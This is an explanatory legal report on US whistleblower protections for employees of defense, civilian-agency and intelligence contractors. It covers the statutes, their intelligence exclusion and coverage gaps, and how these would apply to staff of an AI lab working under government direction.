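# Whistleblower protection for employees of US defense and intelligence contractors, and what it would mean for a nationalized AI lab

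## The laws that protect contractor employees

In the United States, whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. Congress has written these laws for one group of workers at a time. Federal civil servants have one set, members of the armed forces have another, and employees of government contractors fall under several more, depending on which agency is paying.

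A contractor employee works for a company, university or other institution that holds a federal contract, subcontract or grant. That institution, rather than the government, hires and pays the employee and decides whether to dismiss them. Examples include an engineer at a manufacturer that builds fighter aircraft for the Air Force and an analyst whom a consulting firm places at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The analyst may do the same work for the same official as a civil servant at the next desk, yet have quite different rights after reporting a crime.

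Federal law (5 U.S.C. 2302) protects civil servants from retaliation for whistleblowing. It covers personnel actions such as appointments, transfers, discipline and performance evaluations. An official with power over these actions may not use it, or threaten to use it, because an employee or job applicant disclosed what they reasonably believed to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste of public money, an official's abuse of power, or a serious and specific threat to public health or safety. The law also protects a civil servant who refuses an order that would require breaking the law. Someone punished for either act can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates and can press for a correction. The case can then go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, and from there to a federal court of appeals.

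Section 2302 does not protect contractor employees, because it covers only people who hold, or apply for, a position in a federal agency. A contractor employee works for a company, so when the company fires that person, no federal official has taken a personnel action, at least on paper. Section 2302 also excludes the main intelligence agencies and the FBI, so even a civil servant at the CIA has to rely on other laws.

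If the government took over an AI developer, or came to direct it closely, the developer's staff could end up in the same position as the analyst at the NSA, employed by a company but doing secret work under government direction. Their protection when they reported a danger would then depend more on which agency held the contract than on how serious the danger was.

A contractor employee who reports misconduct will often deal with an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates a federal agency from within. The inspector general's office receives reports of wrongdoing and investigates claims that an employer punished someone for making one. Such punishment, called reprisal, means dismissal, demotion or other adverse treatment because of a protected act. A report is a protected disclosure only if both its content and its recipient meet the terms of a whistleblower statute. The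 statutes described below do not protect a worker for reporting fraud to a newspaper, even if the report is true.

Secrecy complicates the protection of contractor employees. Classified information is information that the executive branch has ordered its staff and contractors to keep secret in the interest of national defense or foreign relations. It has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and some programs have further restrictions. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision that he or she may have access, and a need to know the particular material. The government grants the clearance and can withdraw it. A contractor employee whose whole job is classified will usually lose the job if the clearance is withdrawn, and the company can truthfully say it had no choice.

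### The statutes side by side

| Law | Whom it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees of the Defense Department and NASA | The Defense Department's or NASA's inspector general investigates and the agency head decides; the worker can sue if the agency denies relief or takes too long |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | The same kinds of worker at civilian agencies | The same steps, through the civilian agency's own inspector general and head |
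| 50 U.S.C. 3234(c) | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees of a covered intelligence element | The President, who must provide for enforcement along the lines of the civil servants' law |
| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Federal and contractor employees of any agency, when an official acts against their security clearance in retaliation | The agency itself, on an internal appeal, and then the Director of National Intelligence; no right to court review |
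| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 | Employees and contractor employees of intelligence elements who want to take an "urgent concern" to Congress | Nobody, as far as reprisals go: the act opens a channel through the inspector general and provides no remedy |
| Energy Department nuclear rules (42 U.S.C. 5851 and the regulation at 10 C.F.R. part 708) | Employees of the department's nuclear contractors; the statute also covers workers at commercial nuclear plants | The Labor Department under the statute, the Energy Department under the regulation |

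In the table, an intelligence element is any agency or office in the intelligence community, as listed in 50 U.S.C. 3003(4). A *covered* intelligence element is one on a shorter list in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* section. That list includes the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The President can add other units whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The section expressly excludes the FBI.

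Sections 4701 and 4712 are nearly identical, and both exclude elements of the intelligence community and disclosures connected with them. Both eventually allow a suit in federal court, with a jury if either side requests one. Section 3234(c) gives employees of intelligence contractors no comparable right to sue, and section 3341(j) disclaims any right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

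The nuclear rules are separate for historical reasons. The Energy Department owns its nuclear weapons laboratories but hires companies and universities to run them, so nearly everyone who works there is a contractor employee.

### How Congress built them

The defense statute dates from October 1986. According to the notes to the current U.S. Code text, it had no subsection on remedies until 1994. It prohibited reprisals and had an inspector general investigate complaints, but gave no one the power to reinstate a fired worker. In 1991 Congress ordered that the section not apply while a companion provision was in force, and it rewrote that order the next year. A general revision in 1994 allowed the agency head to order reinstatement and back pay. Apart from a technical correction, Congress did not change the text again until 2008.

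The table therefore compares the January 2007 text of the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section, when it was still numbered 10 U.S.C. 2409, with the August 2025 text.

| | January 2007 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected workers | Employees of a contractor | Employees of a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee or personal services contractor |
| Subject of the report | A "substantial violation of law" related to a contract | Gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, any violation of law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
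| Recipients | A member of Congress, or an authorized official of an agency or the Justice Department | Seven groups, including inspectors general, congressional committee staff, courts and the company's own managers responsible for dealing with misconduct |
| Time for the investigation | No limit | 180 days, with up to 180 more if the worker agrees |
| Agency head's duty | "May" order relief | Must order or deny relief within 30 days of the inspector general's report |
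| Lawsuit by the worker | None | In federal court, with a jury on request |
| Intelligence contractors | No exclusion | Excluded |

In 2007, the statute would not have protected a subcontractor's engineer who told her own manager that a part was likely to fail and injure a crew. It did not cover subcontractor employees or reports to a manager, and it covered dangers only if they involved a violation of law, which hers might not have. Workers who met every requirement had little more protection, because the inspector general had no deadline and the agency head had no duty to act. A court of appeals could review an order from the agency head, but if the agency took no action on the complaint, there was no order to review.

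Congress addressed that last problem first. In January 2008 it set deadlines for the inspector general and the agency head, and let the worker bring a fresh lawsuit against the contractor if the agency denied relief or missed its deadline. The same amendments lengthened the list of recipients for protected reports and dropped the word "substantial" before "violation of law". A larger revision followed in January 2013 in the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year to set defense policy. The revision extended the law to subcontractors and to reports made to company managers, and barred employers from making workers sign the rights away. It also adopted the standard of proof from the civil servants' law, which is easier for the worker to meet than the standard in an ordinary employment suit.

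The 2013 act also narrowed the law for people who work on intelligence contracts. The 2007 text had no exception for intelligence work, so an employee of a company with an NSA contract had a claim, at least on the face of the text, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The intelligence exclusion has barred such claims since 2013, even though the statute now covers many more subjects and provides much fuller procedures.

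The law for civilian agencies changed in much the same way a few years later. The earlier civilian statute, 41 U.S.C. 265, matched the old defense text almost word for word, including the phrase "substantial violation of law" and the lack of a right to sue. The act of January 2013 created the much broader 41 U.S.C. 4712 alongside it as a four-year pilot program starting in mid-2013. Congress made the program permanent in December 2016, about six months before it would have expired. The same 2016 law added personal services contractors, who work for an agency under their own individual contracts, to the prohibitions in both the defense and civilian statutes.

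Congress extended the defense statute's prohibition to grantees in 2014, but the paragraph on remedies still let the agency head give orders only to "the contractor". A university with a defense grant therefore broke the law if it punished a whistleblower, yet it was doubtful that the agency head could make it stop. Congress corrected the wording in December 2022. In both statutes, the remedies now apply to every kind of employer that the prohibition covers, and an agency head can also consider disciplining a government official involved in the reprisal. Congress had made a similar, partial correction to the civilian statute in 2020, according to the notes in PolicyRisk's *Enhancement of Contractor Protection From Reprisal for Disclosure of Certain Information*, a reprint of section 4712.

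Intelligence contractors were the last to get protection from reprisal. The 1998 act gave them and intelligence civil servants a lawful way to bring a serious matter to the congressional intelligence committees. It did not protect either group from reprisal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018). President Obama issued the first specific protections in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19, which did not mention contractors.

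Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, gave classified documents to the press the following year and claimed that contractor employees had no protected way to complain. He was partly right. Contractor employees could use the 1998 channel, but they had no clear statutory remedy if their company then fired them.

Congress turned the directive into statute in July 2014, again leaving out contractors. The intelligence agencies' own implementing directive did protect them, but only from retaliation through their security clearances. In 2015, Senator Claire McCaskill introduced a bill to extend the defense contractor statute to intelligence contractors and protect classified evidence in court. Neither that bill nor a second attempt in 2017 got out of committee.

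In January 2018, Congress instead protected employees of intelligence contractors through one section of a law renewing the government's foreign surveillance powers. The new rights, now in sections 3234(c) and 3341(j) of the intelligence statutes, prohibited reprisal but did not include the right to go to court that McCaskill's 2015 bill had proposed. The prohibition was also narrow. *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reproduces the original subsection on contractor employees, which bound only people employed by the contractors. It did not cover an agency official who wanted a troublesome contractor employee removed.

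Congress closed that gap in March 2022 by barring agency employees from retaliating. The same law prohibited threats of retaliation as well as completed actions, and it protected reports of "mismanagement", where contractor employees had previously needed to show gross mismanagement. It also required the President to model enforcement on the civil servants' system as far as possible; the earlier text had required only that the President provide for enforcement. In December 2022 Congress extended protection to reports made to supervisors at the contractor itself, nearly ten years after it had done so for employees of defense contractors. The House debated another expansion, S. 4631, on November 30, 2026, and postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

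## Finding the law that covers a worker

A contractor employee who has seen wrongdoing can find the right statute by asking four questions in order: which agency awarded the contract, whether the employer works for an intelligence element, whether the report concerns that intelligence work, and, if it does, whether section 3234(c) applies instead. It is best to answer these before reporting anything, because each statute has its own list of permitted recipients.

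### The agency that awarded the contract

Section 4701 applies to contracts and grants from the Defense Department (including the military services), NASA and the Coast Guard. Section 4712 applies to those from other agencies. The agency that awarded the contract determines which section applies, wherever the employee works. An employee of a subcontractor therefore has to trace the chain of contracts up to the company that deals directly with the government and find out which agency signed with it. The first six characters of the contract number identify the office that issued it.

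These laws still apply when a company sells the government an ordinary commercial product. The Defense Department's procurement rule, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, requires a clause on whistleblower rights in all the department's contracts, including those for commercial products and services. The civilian law, section 4712, has a cutoff date that matters only for very long-running contracts. According to the statutory notes that PolicyRisk reprints, it covers contracts and grants from July 2013 onward, orders placed since then under older contracts, and older contracts that the parties have since amended to include it.

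The Coast Guard fits badly into this division. In peacetime it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of subpart*, part of the government-wide procurement rules, takes its contracts out of the section 4712 rules and places them under section 4701. Section 4701 protects reports of mismanagement, waste and lawbreaking only if they concern the contracts, grants or funds of the Defense Department or NASA, and only those two agencies' inspectors general take complaints under it. Its text covers a shipyard worker on a Coast Guard contract who reports a danger to public safety, but does not clearly cover the same worker reporting fraud on the contract. A lawyer could argue that section 4712 covers any "Federal contract" and has no exception for the Coast Guard, so only a regulation keeps the worker from using it.

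### The intelligence exclusion

Sections 4701 and 4712 contain almost the same two-clause exclusion. Under one clause, the section does not apply to any intelligence element. That clause alone has little effect on contractor employees, because a company that works for the NSA is not itself an intelligence element. Reading it to exclude every contract that an intelligence element awards would make the other clause redundant.

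The other clause removes particular reports from protection. It applies only if the worker's employer is a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee or personal services contractor of an intelligence element. If so, the worker loses protection for any disclosure that meets either of two tests:

- **The subject test:** the disclosure relates to an activity of an intelligence element.
- **The discovery test:** the information came to light during services provided to an intelligence element.

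The exclusion therefore depends on the report as well as on the job. Suppose a technician works in data centers that her company maintains for an Army supply depot and for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Section 4701 protects her report of faked fire-safety checks at the Army site but not a separate report of the same fakery at the DIA site. If she puts both findings in one memo, the statute has no rule for separating them, and the company could argue that the whole memo relates to the DIA, which she would avoid by writing two memos.

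Large companies usually meet the condition about the employer, because one NSA contract meets it for the entire staff, including the people who build trucks for the Army. Those workers can still use section 4701 if their reports meet neither test, and a report about truck brakes normally meets neither.

An electrician whose firm only wires Army barracks might learn that an NSA contractor is billing for work it never did. His report may well relate to an activity of the NSA, but the exclusion does not apply to him because his employer does no work for any intelligence element. Section 4701 covers the report because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the false bills concern a department contract.

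Neither test requires that the information be secret or have anything to do with spying. A cleaner at CIA headquarters who reports exposed asbestos is probably not describing an intelligence activity in any ordinary sense, but the discovery test excludes her from section 4712 because she found the asbestos while her employer was serving the CIA. The test also excludes reports about other agencies' contracts. If a contractor's analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery, finds emails showing that her employer overcharges the Air Force, section 4701 does not protect her, because she found the emails while working for the NGA.

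The Defense Department's rule and NASA's *Scope of subpart* word the subject test more loosely than the statute does. Both exclude a disclosure that relates to "an activity or an element" of the intelligence community, where the statute has "an activity of an element". Under the looser wording, a report that merely mentions an intelligence agency might be excluded even if it had nothing to do with the agency's activities. The government-wide rule for civilian agencies keeps the statutory wording, so this looks like a copying error, and a court should apply the statute. An investigator working from the regulation might not notice the difference.

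### Where section 3234(c) takes over

For a worker who loses the protection of section 4701 or 4712 in this way, the next statute to check is section 3234(c), which protects employees of the covered intelligence elements' contractors but gives them no right to sue. It covers reports of any violation of federal law, even if no intelligence contract is involved. The NGA analyst who found the Air Force overcharges is therefore protected if she reports them to her supervisor or to the appropriate inspector general. She may not be protected if she reports them to a Justice Department prosecutor, because section 3234(c), unlike section 4701, does not list prosecutors among the permitted recipients.

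Section 3234(c) does not cover everyone the exclusion removes, because the two provisions use different lists of agencies. The exclusion uses the National Security Act's full definition of the intelligence community, while section 3234(c) uses the shorter list of covered intelligence elements.

| Unit | Does the exclusion apply to its contractors' staff? | Is it a covered element under section 3234? | What protects them from dismissal if the exclusion applies |
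|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes | Section 3234(c) |
| NSA | Yes | Yes | Section 3234(c) |
| DIA | Yes | Yes | Section 3234(c) |
| NGA | Yes | Yes | Section 3234(c) |
| National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) | Yes | Yes | Section 3234(c) |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Yes | Yes | Section 3234(c) |
| Other Defense Department offices that collect intelligence through reconnaissance programs | Yes | Only if the President designates them | Neither statute |
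| Intelligence elements of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard | Yes | Only if the President designates them | Neither statute |
| Intelligence elements of the FBI | Yes | No, by express exception | A separate 2018 provision for FBI contractors |
| Intelligence element of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Yes | Only if the President designates it | Neither statute |
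| Intelligence element of the Energy Department | Yes | Only if the President designates it | Neither statute, though the department's own contractor rules may apply |
| Intelligence offices of the State, Treasury and Homeland Security Departments | Yes | Only if the President designates them | Neither statute |

For the armed forces, the FBI, the DEA and the Energy Department, the longer list includes only their intelligence elements. A contractor employee who maintains Army helicopters or files the FBI's personnel records does not serve an intelligence element, so the ordinary statute still applies.

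The lists differ because Congress took the shorter one from the civil servants' law. Section 2302 excludes the six agencies at the top of the table, the FBI and any unit that the President designates. Section 3234 gives a substitute to civil servants at the six agencies and the designated units, and the FBI's employees have their own statute, so civil servants whom section 2302 excludes have another law to use. For example, a civilian analyst in Army intelligence stays under section 2302 unless the President designates her unit, in which case section 3234 covers her. But contractor employees whose agency is only on the longer list lose their ordinary protection and don't get the substitute.

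### Contractors whom neither statute covers

The workers left out include an interpreter with a contractor of Army intelligence, a programmer with a contractor of the Treasury's intelligence office and a data analyst with a contractor of the DEA's intelligence office. If the company fires one of them for reporting a crime they discovered in that work, they have no claim under section 4701, 4712 or 3234(c). The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) described the January 2018 changes, which covered the six agencies and the FBI, as a response to "perceived gaps in protections for IC contractors".

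The President could bring more units under section 3234 by designating them. The U.S. Code's text of the section and its notes list no designated units, so a lawyer would have to look for a separate presidential determination covering the client's unit. To designate a unit, the President would have to find that its main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which would be hard to show for the DEA's drug intelligence staff. Designation would give contractor employees some protection, but it would also remove the unit's civil servants from section 2302 and its independent enforcement system.

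Adding a unit to the longer list is easier. The President can do it alone, or the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned can do it jointly. Two officials can therefore remove a unit's contractor employees from the coverage of section 4701 or 4712 without anyone having to bring them under section 3234(c).

Some workers may have protection because of their employer's other business. Section 3234 defines a contractor employee by the company's customers and does not require the employee to work on the covered agency's contract. Read literally, it covers an interpreter in Army intelligence if her company also has an NSA contract. An interpreter doing the same work for a small firm whose only customer is Army intelligence would have no protection. A court or an inspector general might not accept such a literal reading, but it is the first interpreter's best argument.

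#### The FBI's contractors

*Public Law 115–118* (2018), the surveillance law that created section 3234(c), contains a separate ban on retaliation by the FBI's contractors. The ban covers all of those contractors, including those with no intelligence work. It protects reports to a supervisor, the inspector general and several internal offices, but not to Congress. It binds the contractor's managers but not FBI officials who want a worker removed. Congress closed that gap for the six agencies in 2022 but not for the FBI's contractors.

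The law also required the Attorney General to write regulations and the President to provide for enforcement. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protection for Federal Bureau of Investigation Employees* (2024), a revision of the department's rules that took effect six years later, covers only FBI employees and job applicants. The laws it lists as its authority do not include the contractor provision. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, compares two statutes that protect FBI whistleblowers. It lists contractors only under the one on security clearances and does not mention the 2018 ban. An FBI contractor's employee thus has a statutory right, which the U.S. Code still prints as a note to the FBI statute, but the department's rules contain no procedure for using it.

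DOJ OIG's *Whistleblower Rights and Protections*, the guidance page of the Justice Department's inspector general, tells all contractor employees that section 4712 protects them and that they can complain to the inspector general's hotline. This is right for most of them, but the page does not mention the intelligence exclusion. Contractor employees who report something learned while working for the intelligence elements of the FBI or the DEA could easily misjudge their position, because the advice is wrong for them.

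#### Other rules that may help

The ban on retaliation through security clearances, section 3341(j), covers employees of every agency's contractors. An Army intelligence official may not take away the clearance of a contractor's interpreter because she reported a crime. The section does not stop her employer from firing her for the report while her clearance remains valid.

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, may offer more protection. Its retaliation clause, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h), lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for trying to stop such fraud, and it has no exclusion for intelligence work. It helps someone who reports false bills, but not someone who reports illegal surveillance or a dangerous system that the company billed for honestly.

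Sections 4701 and 4712 both preserve an employee's other rights. The exclusion therefore does not by itself remove protections under state wrongful-dismissal law or under the Energy Department's separate rules for its nuclear contractors, which may cover laboratory staff who do intelligence work. Another rule bars all agencies from giving contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the proper investigators, but it offers no remedy to someone who has already lost a job.

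### Other transaction agreements

For research and prototypes, the Defense Department often uses an "other transaction" agreement instead of a procurement contract. These agreements avoid most procurement rules and appeal to companies that do not normally work for the government. The department has used them with AI companies, including OpenAI in 2025.

The text of section 4701 suggests that these agreements do not count. It protects employees of contractors and grantees, and the U.S. Code defines a contractor for that section as a person "awarded a contract" and a grantee as one awarded a grant. The statute that authorizes other transactions for research, 10 U.S.C. 4021, defines them as transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements and grants. Congress has also added kinds of employer to section 4701 by name several times, but never holders of other transactions.

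The opposing argument is that an enforceable promise to do work for money is a contract in the ordinary legal sense, and that courts often read laws protecting workers generously. This argument is stronger under section 4712, which does not define "contract" or "grant". Under section 4701, the narrower reading seems more likely, although the text does not settle the question.

A company that holds an other transaction agreement may also hold an ordinary defense contract or grant. If so, its staff are employees of a contractor whatever they work on, and their protection depends on what they report. Section 4701 covers a gross waste of Defense Department funds and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not a contract is involved. It covers mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law only if they relate to a department contract or grant. An engineer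 on a prototype agreement could be protected for reporting that the prototype is likely to injure people, but not for reporting that the company broke the law in testing it. If the company has no ordinary contract or grant, section 4701 probably doesn't protect the engineer for either report.

### Subcontractors, personal services contractors and former employees

Both statutes cover subcontractors, and neither defines the term or limits it to companies directly below the main contractor. A firm that machines a missile part is plainly a subcontractor, but it is less clear whether a firm that sells the missile maker off-the-shelf accounting software is one. The exclusion and section 3234(c) also cover subcontractors, so a small firm can count as doing intelligence work under them without ever having dealt with an intelligence agency.

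Personal services contractors, who contract with an agency as individuals, fit the wording of sections 4701 and 4712 poorly. Each section protects "an employee of" any employer on a list, and the list includes personal services contractors as if they had staff. Congress evidently meant to protect the contractors themselves. In a 2016 report on a bill that proposed the same addition but did not become law, the U.S. House described it as extending protections "to personal services contractors", and the Justice Department's inspector general invites them to file complaints.

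An agency head can order a contractor, subcontractor or grantee to reinstate a worker, but neither statute lets a personal services contractor obtain an order against the agency that dropped them. The agency head can consider disciplining the official responsible. The statutes protect employees, so they may not cover a self-employed consultant whom a contractor hires.

Whether a former employee is covered depends largely on when the report and the reprisal happened. Someone who reports fraud, loses the job and complains afterward is covered, because the statutes let any "person" who has suffered a reprisal complain within three years, and they offer reinstatement, which only makes sense for people who have left. Coverage is less clear when an employee reports fraud, leaves voluntarily, and is then given damaging references by the old employer because of the report. The case is weakest for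 someone who reports only after leaving, since the ban on reprisals protects "an employee" who makes a disclosure, and by then this person was no longer one.

Courts have disagreed about whether similar wording in other laws covers former employees. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), the Supreme Court read "employees" in the retaliation clause of the main employment discrimination law to include former ones. The Tenth Circuit held in 2018 that the False Claims Act's retaliation clause covers only what an employer does during the employment, but the Sixth Circuit held in 2021 that it also protects people who have left. Section 3234(c) also protects employees, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers former ones. Under that section, a report does not lose protection because the events happened long ago, so someone who learned of a crime years earlier and still works for the contractor can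 report it now.

### Eight workers

The examples below assume that each worker reasonably believes what they report and reports it to a recipient listed in the relevant statute. The last column covers dismissal and similar treatment by the employer.

| Worker and report | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A welder at a subcontractor on a Navy ship reports faked weld inspections | The Navy awarded the main contract, and the firm does no intelligence work | Section 4701 |
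| A university researcher on a National Institutes of Health grant reports misuse of the money | A civilian agency awarded the grant | Section 4712 |
| A mechanic on an Army truck contract reports faulty brakes; the company also has an NSA contract | The employer serves an intelligence element, but the report meets neither test | Section 4701 |
| An analyst whom a consulting firm places at the NSA reports illegal surveillance | The report meets both tests, and the NSA is a covered element | Section 3234(c) |
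| An analyst working at the NGA finds that her employer overcharges the Air Force | The subject is an ordinary contract, but she discovered it while serving the NGA | Section 3234(c) |
| An interpreter reports illegal detentions; the firm works only for Army intelligence | The report meets both tests, and Army intelligence is not a covered element unless the President designates it | Neither statute; section 3341(j) protects only the clearance |
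| A programmer at a firm that maintains an FBI counterintelligence database reports illegal searches | The exclusion removes section 4712, and section 3234 leaves out the FBI | The 2018 ban for FBI contractors, with no procedure in the department's 2024 rules |
| An engineer reports a dangerous drone; the company's only federal agreement is a Defense Department other transaction | The agreement is probably neither a contract nor a grant | Probably no protection under section 4701 |

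## What may be reported, and to whom

Sections 4701 and 4712 protect a worker's report only if it describes one of five kinds of misconduct and goes to one of seven kinds of recipient. An employer that fires someone over any other report violates neither section, however serious the matter.

### The five kinds of misconduct

| Category | Must it relate to a contract or grant? | How courts and tribunals read it |
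|---|---|---|
| Gross mismanagement | Yes | An error so serious that reasonable people could not disagree about it |
| Gross waste | No, but the money must be the government's | Spending far out of proportion to the benefit the government could expect |
| Abuse of authority | Yes | Both statutes contain a definition, discussed below |
| Violation of a law, rule or regulation | Yes, including the bidding and negotiation | The text sets no minimum level of seriousness |
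| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No | Depends on how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be |

Most of these readings come from the civil servants' law, section 2302, which has almost the same wording and has been interpreted in many more decisions. The Merit Systems Protection Board developed the test for waste. The test for danger comes from *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many civil service cases. Both contractor statutes also protect a worker who starts or gives evidence in a court or administrative proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a contract.

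The word "gross" sets a high bar, as the Eleventh Circuit's *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia* (2022) illustrates. Fuerst was a lawyer for the authority, a public body that builds subsidized housing with federal grants. Its new chief executive wanted to hold up deals with a developer until the developer accepted worse terms. Fuerst warned the authority's investment committee that the delay could cost the project its tax credits and put the federal grant at risk. The authority fired her a few weeks later, and the court dismissed her suit. It said that section 4712 does not let an employee "blow the whistle before the foul". The committee had not yet adopted the plan, and the developer might have given in before any deadline passed, so she had reported only a dispute over negotiating tactics.

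That reasoning is a problem for people whose job is to spot trouble early, because a worker who waits until the mistake has happened has a stronger claim but can no longer prevent it. The danger category may work differently, because a danger is a harm that has not happened yet, and the Eleventh Circuit did not consider that category. An engineer who thinks a planned test could injure people would do better to describe the likely injuries than to call the plan bad management.

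### What counts as a reasonable belief

An employee can be wrong and still be protected, because the statutes cover information that the employee "reasonably believes" is evidence of misconduct. Courts ask whether a neutral person who knew the same essential facts would have reached the same conclusion. Whether colleagues agree does not settle the question, since, as the Eleventh Circuit pointed out, people who fear for their own jobs may keep quiet.

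A disclosure must also convey that something is wrong. In the Ninth Circuit's *Krzesni v. Wellpinit School District* (2026), a school district had spent about $55,000 of federal grant money on a trip to Hawaii without the required approval. David Krzesni, who managed the grant, listed the cost in an annual report to the government. He later said he had also asked a supervisor, "So this is how we do things?" The court held that neither was a protected disclosure, because the annual report presented the trip as a good use of the grant and the question contained no information. A federal official described the spending to Krzesni as fraud, but only on the day the district decided not to renew his contract, which was too late to make the decision a reprisal.

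Workers are better off stating a suspected violation explicitly. Writing "we spent this money without approval, and I think that breaks the grant rules" is a disclosure, but entering the same figure in a routine form may not be.

Technical disputes are harder for a judge to settle. Marseilles Jefferson ran cybersecurity for a contractor at an Air Force simulation center in Germany. A new Air Force security manager told him to leave temporary computers out of the vulnerability scans. Jefferson objected that he could find no such exception in the Defense Department's guidance, asked for written confirmation, and complained to the Air Force and his own managers. The company later fired him, and in court its expert called his concerns unreasonable. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington sent his section 4701 claim to trial (*Jefferson v. Science Applications International Corporation*,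 Law.co, 2026). Jefferson also had long experience in the field, so a jury would have to decide between him and the expert.

### The tie to the contract

Many workplace complaints fail because they have too little to do with what the government is buying. The main decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Sana Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023). Kappouta was an interpreter on a Defense Department contract in Baghdad. A drunken co-worker shoved her in the embassy bar, and she reported it after embassy security officers and her employer pressed her to. By her account, the company then tried to transfer her because of the report, and fired her after she initially refused to go. The Defense Department's inspector general found in her favor and recommended reinstatement.

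She lost in court. The Ninth Circuit held that a violation of law relates to a contract if it relates to the contract's purpose or affects the services the contractor provides, and the shove did neither. The court also rejected her argument that the contract's clauses on ethics and criminal conduct connected the shove to the contract, because on that view every quarrel between contractor employees would fall under the statute. A report that drunken interpreters were mistranslating for the Army would probably have met the test.

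The court contrasted her case with *Cody v. ManTech* (2018), in which the Fourth Circuit let employees use the same statute. They had warned that their company was winning contracts with labor estimates it knew were too low, which would have left the government to pay the overruns.

The tie matters less under section 3234(c), which covers a violation of any federal law. Simple assault is a federal crime in some places under US control, so an interpreter for an NSA contractor who reported a shove like Kappouta's might have had protection. The section also covers evidence that a colleague has looked at or shared classified information without authorization.

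### Abuse of authority

Abuse of authority is the only category that both statutes define. Section 4701 defines it as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" that is inconsistent with the Defense Department's mission or with the successful performance of one of its contracts or grants. Section 4712 has the same definition for civilian agencies.

The definition of abuse of authority leaves out conduct that serves the agency's mission. Suppose an Army official tells the contractor that runs a base's security cameras to film the homes of people who protest outside the gate. The official has thought it through, and the footage does help protect the base. An employee of the contractor who reports the filming would struggle to show that the order was arbitrary or inconsistent with the Army's mission. If the filming breaks a law, the employee can rely on the protection for reporting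 violations of law instead. If no law forbids it, the report probably has no protection, although many people would call the order an abuse of power.

Abuse of authority is defined more broadly for civil servants. The Merit Systems Protection Board asks whether an official's arbitrary use of power harmed someone's rights or brought personal gain to the official or to people the official favored, so harm to one person's rights can be enough. Section 3234(c) protects reports of abuse of authority without defining the term. An inspector general could adopt the board's definition, which would give employees of an NSA contractor broader protection on this point than employees of an Army contractor.

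The contractors' definition still covers a lot of conduct, such as an official steering work to a friend's firm at the expense of the contract. The judge in Jefferson's case thought a jury could apply it to Jefferson's complaints that officials were getting around department policy and retaliating against him.

### Who may receive a report

| Recipient | Sections 4701 and 4712 | Section 3234(c) |
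|---|---|---|
| Congress | Any member, or a representative of any committee | Only the intelligence committees and their members |
| Inspectors general | Any federal inspector general | The appropriate one for the employer's or contracting agency, or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Yes | No |
| The contracting agency | An employee responsible for overseeing or managing contracts | A supervisor responsible for the subject, up to the agency head |
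| Justice Department and other law enforcement | An authorized official | No |
| Courts and grand juries | Yes | Only testimony or statements connected with a complaint, appeal or grievance |
| The worker's own company | A manager or other employee responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct | Any supervisor in the worker's direct chain of command, or one responsible for the subject, up to the head of the company |
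| Director of National Intelligence | No | Yes, or a person the director designates |

Section 3234(c) also protects someone who follows the separate procedure for taking an urgent concern to Congress.

Workers most often tell their own boss first, and the statutes differ on whether that report is protected. Section 3234(c) covers reports to any direct supervisor. Sections 4701 and 4712 cover them only if the supervisor's job includes dealing with misconduct, and neither section gives a test for this. A site manager who has to pass on safety complaints under company policy probably qualifies, but a team leader who only draws up the shifts may not. Sending a copy to the compliance office or the inspector general removes the doubt.

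It is also unclear whether sections 4701 and 4712 protect a worker who complains only to the person responsible for the misconduct. Fuerst's employer argued that they do not, and the Eleventh Circuit left the question open. Section 3234 mostly settles the question for intelligence contractors. Under it, a report of mismanagement, waste, abuse or danger still counts if the supervisor who received it took part in the wrongdoing. It also counts if the worker made it orally, while off duty or as part of normal duties, or if it repeated something already known. Sections 4701 and 4712 have no such list, so a company could argue that a quality inspector's findings are part of her job and therefore not protected.

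Neither list includes journalists, the public, outside experts, trade unions or campaign groups. Foreign bodies are almost entirely missing too. Sections 4701 and 4712 refer to a "law enforcement agency" and a "court" without limiting either to the United States, but a worker who relied on that to report to a foreign regulator would be taking a large risk.

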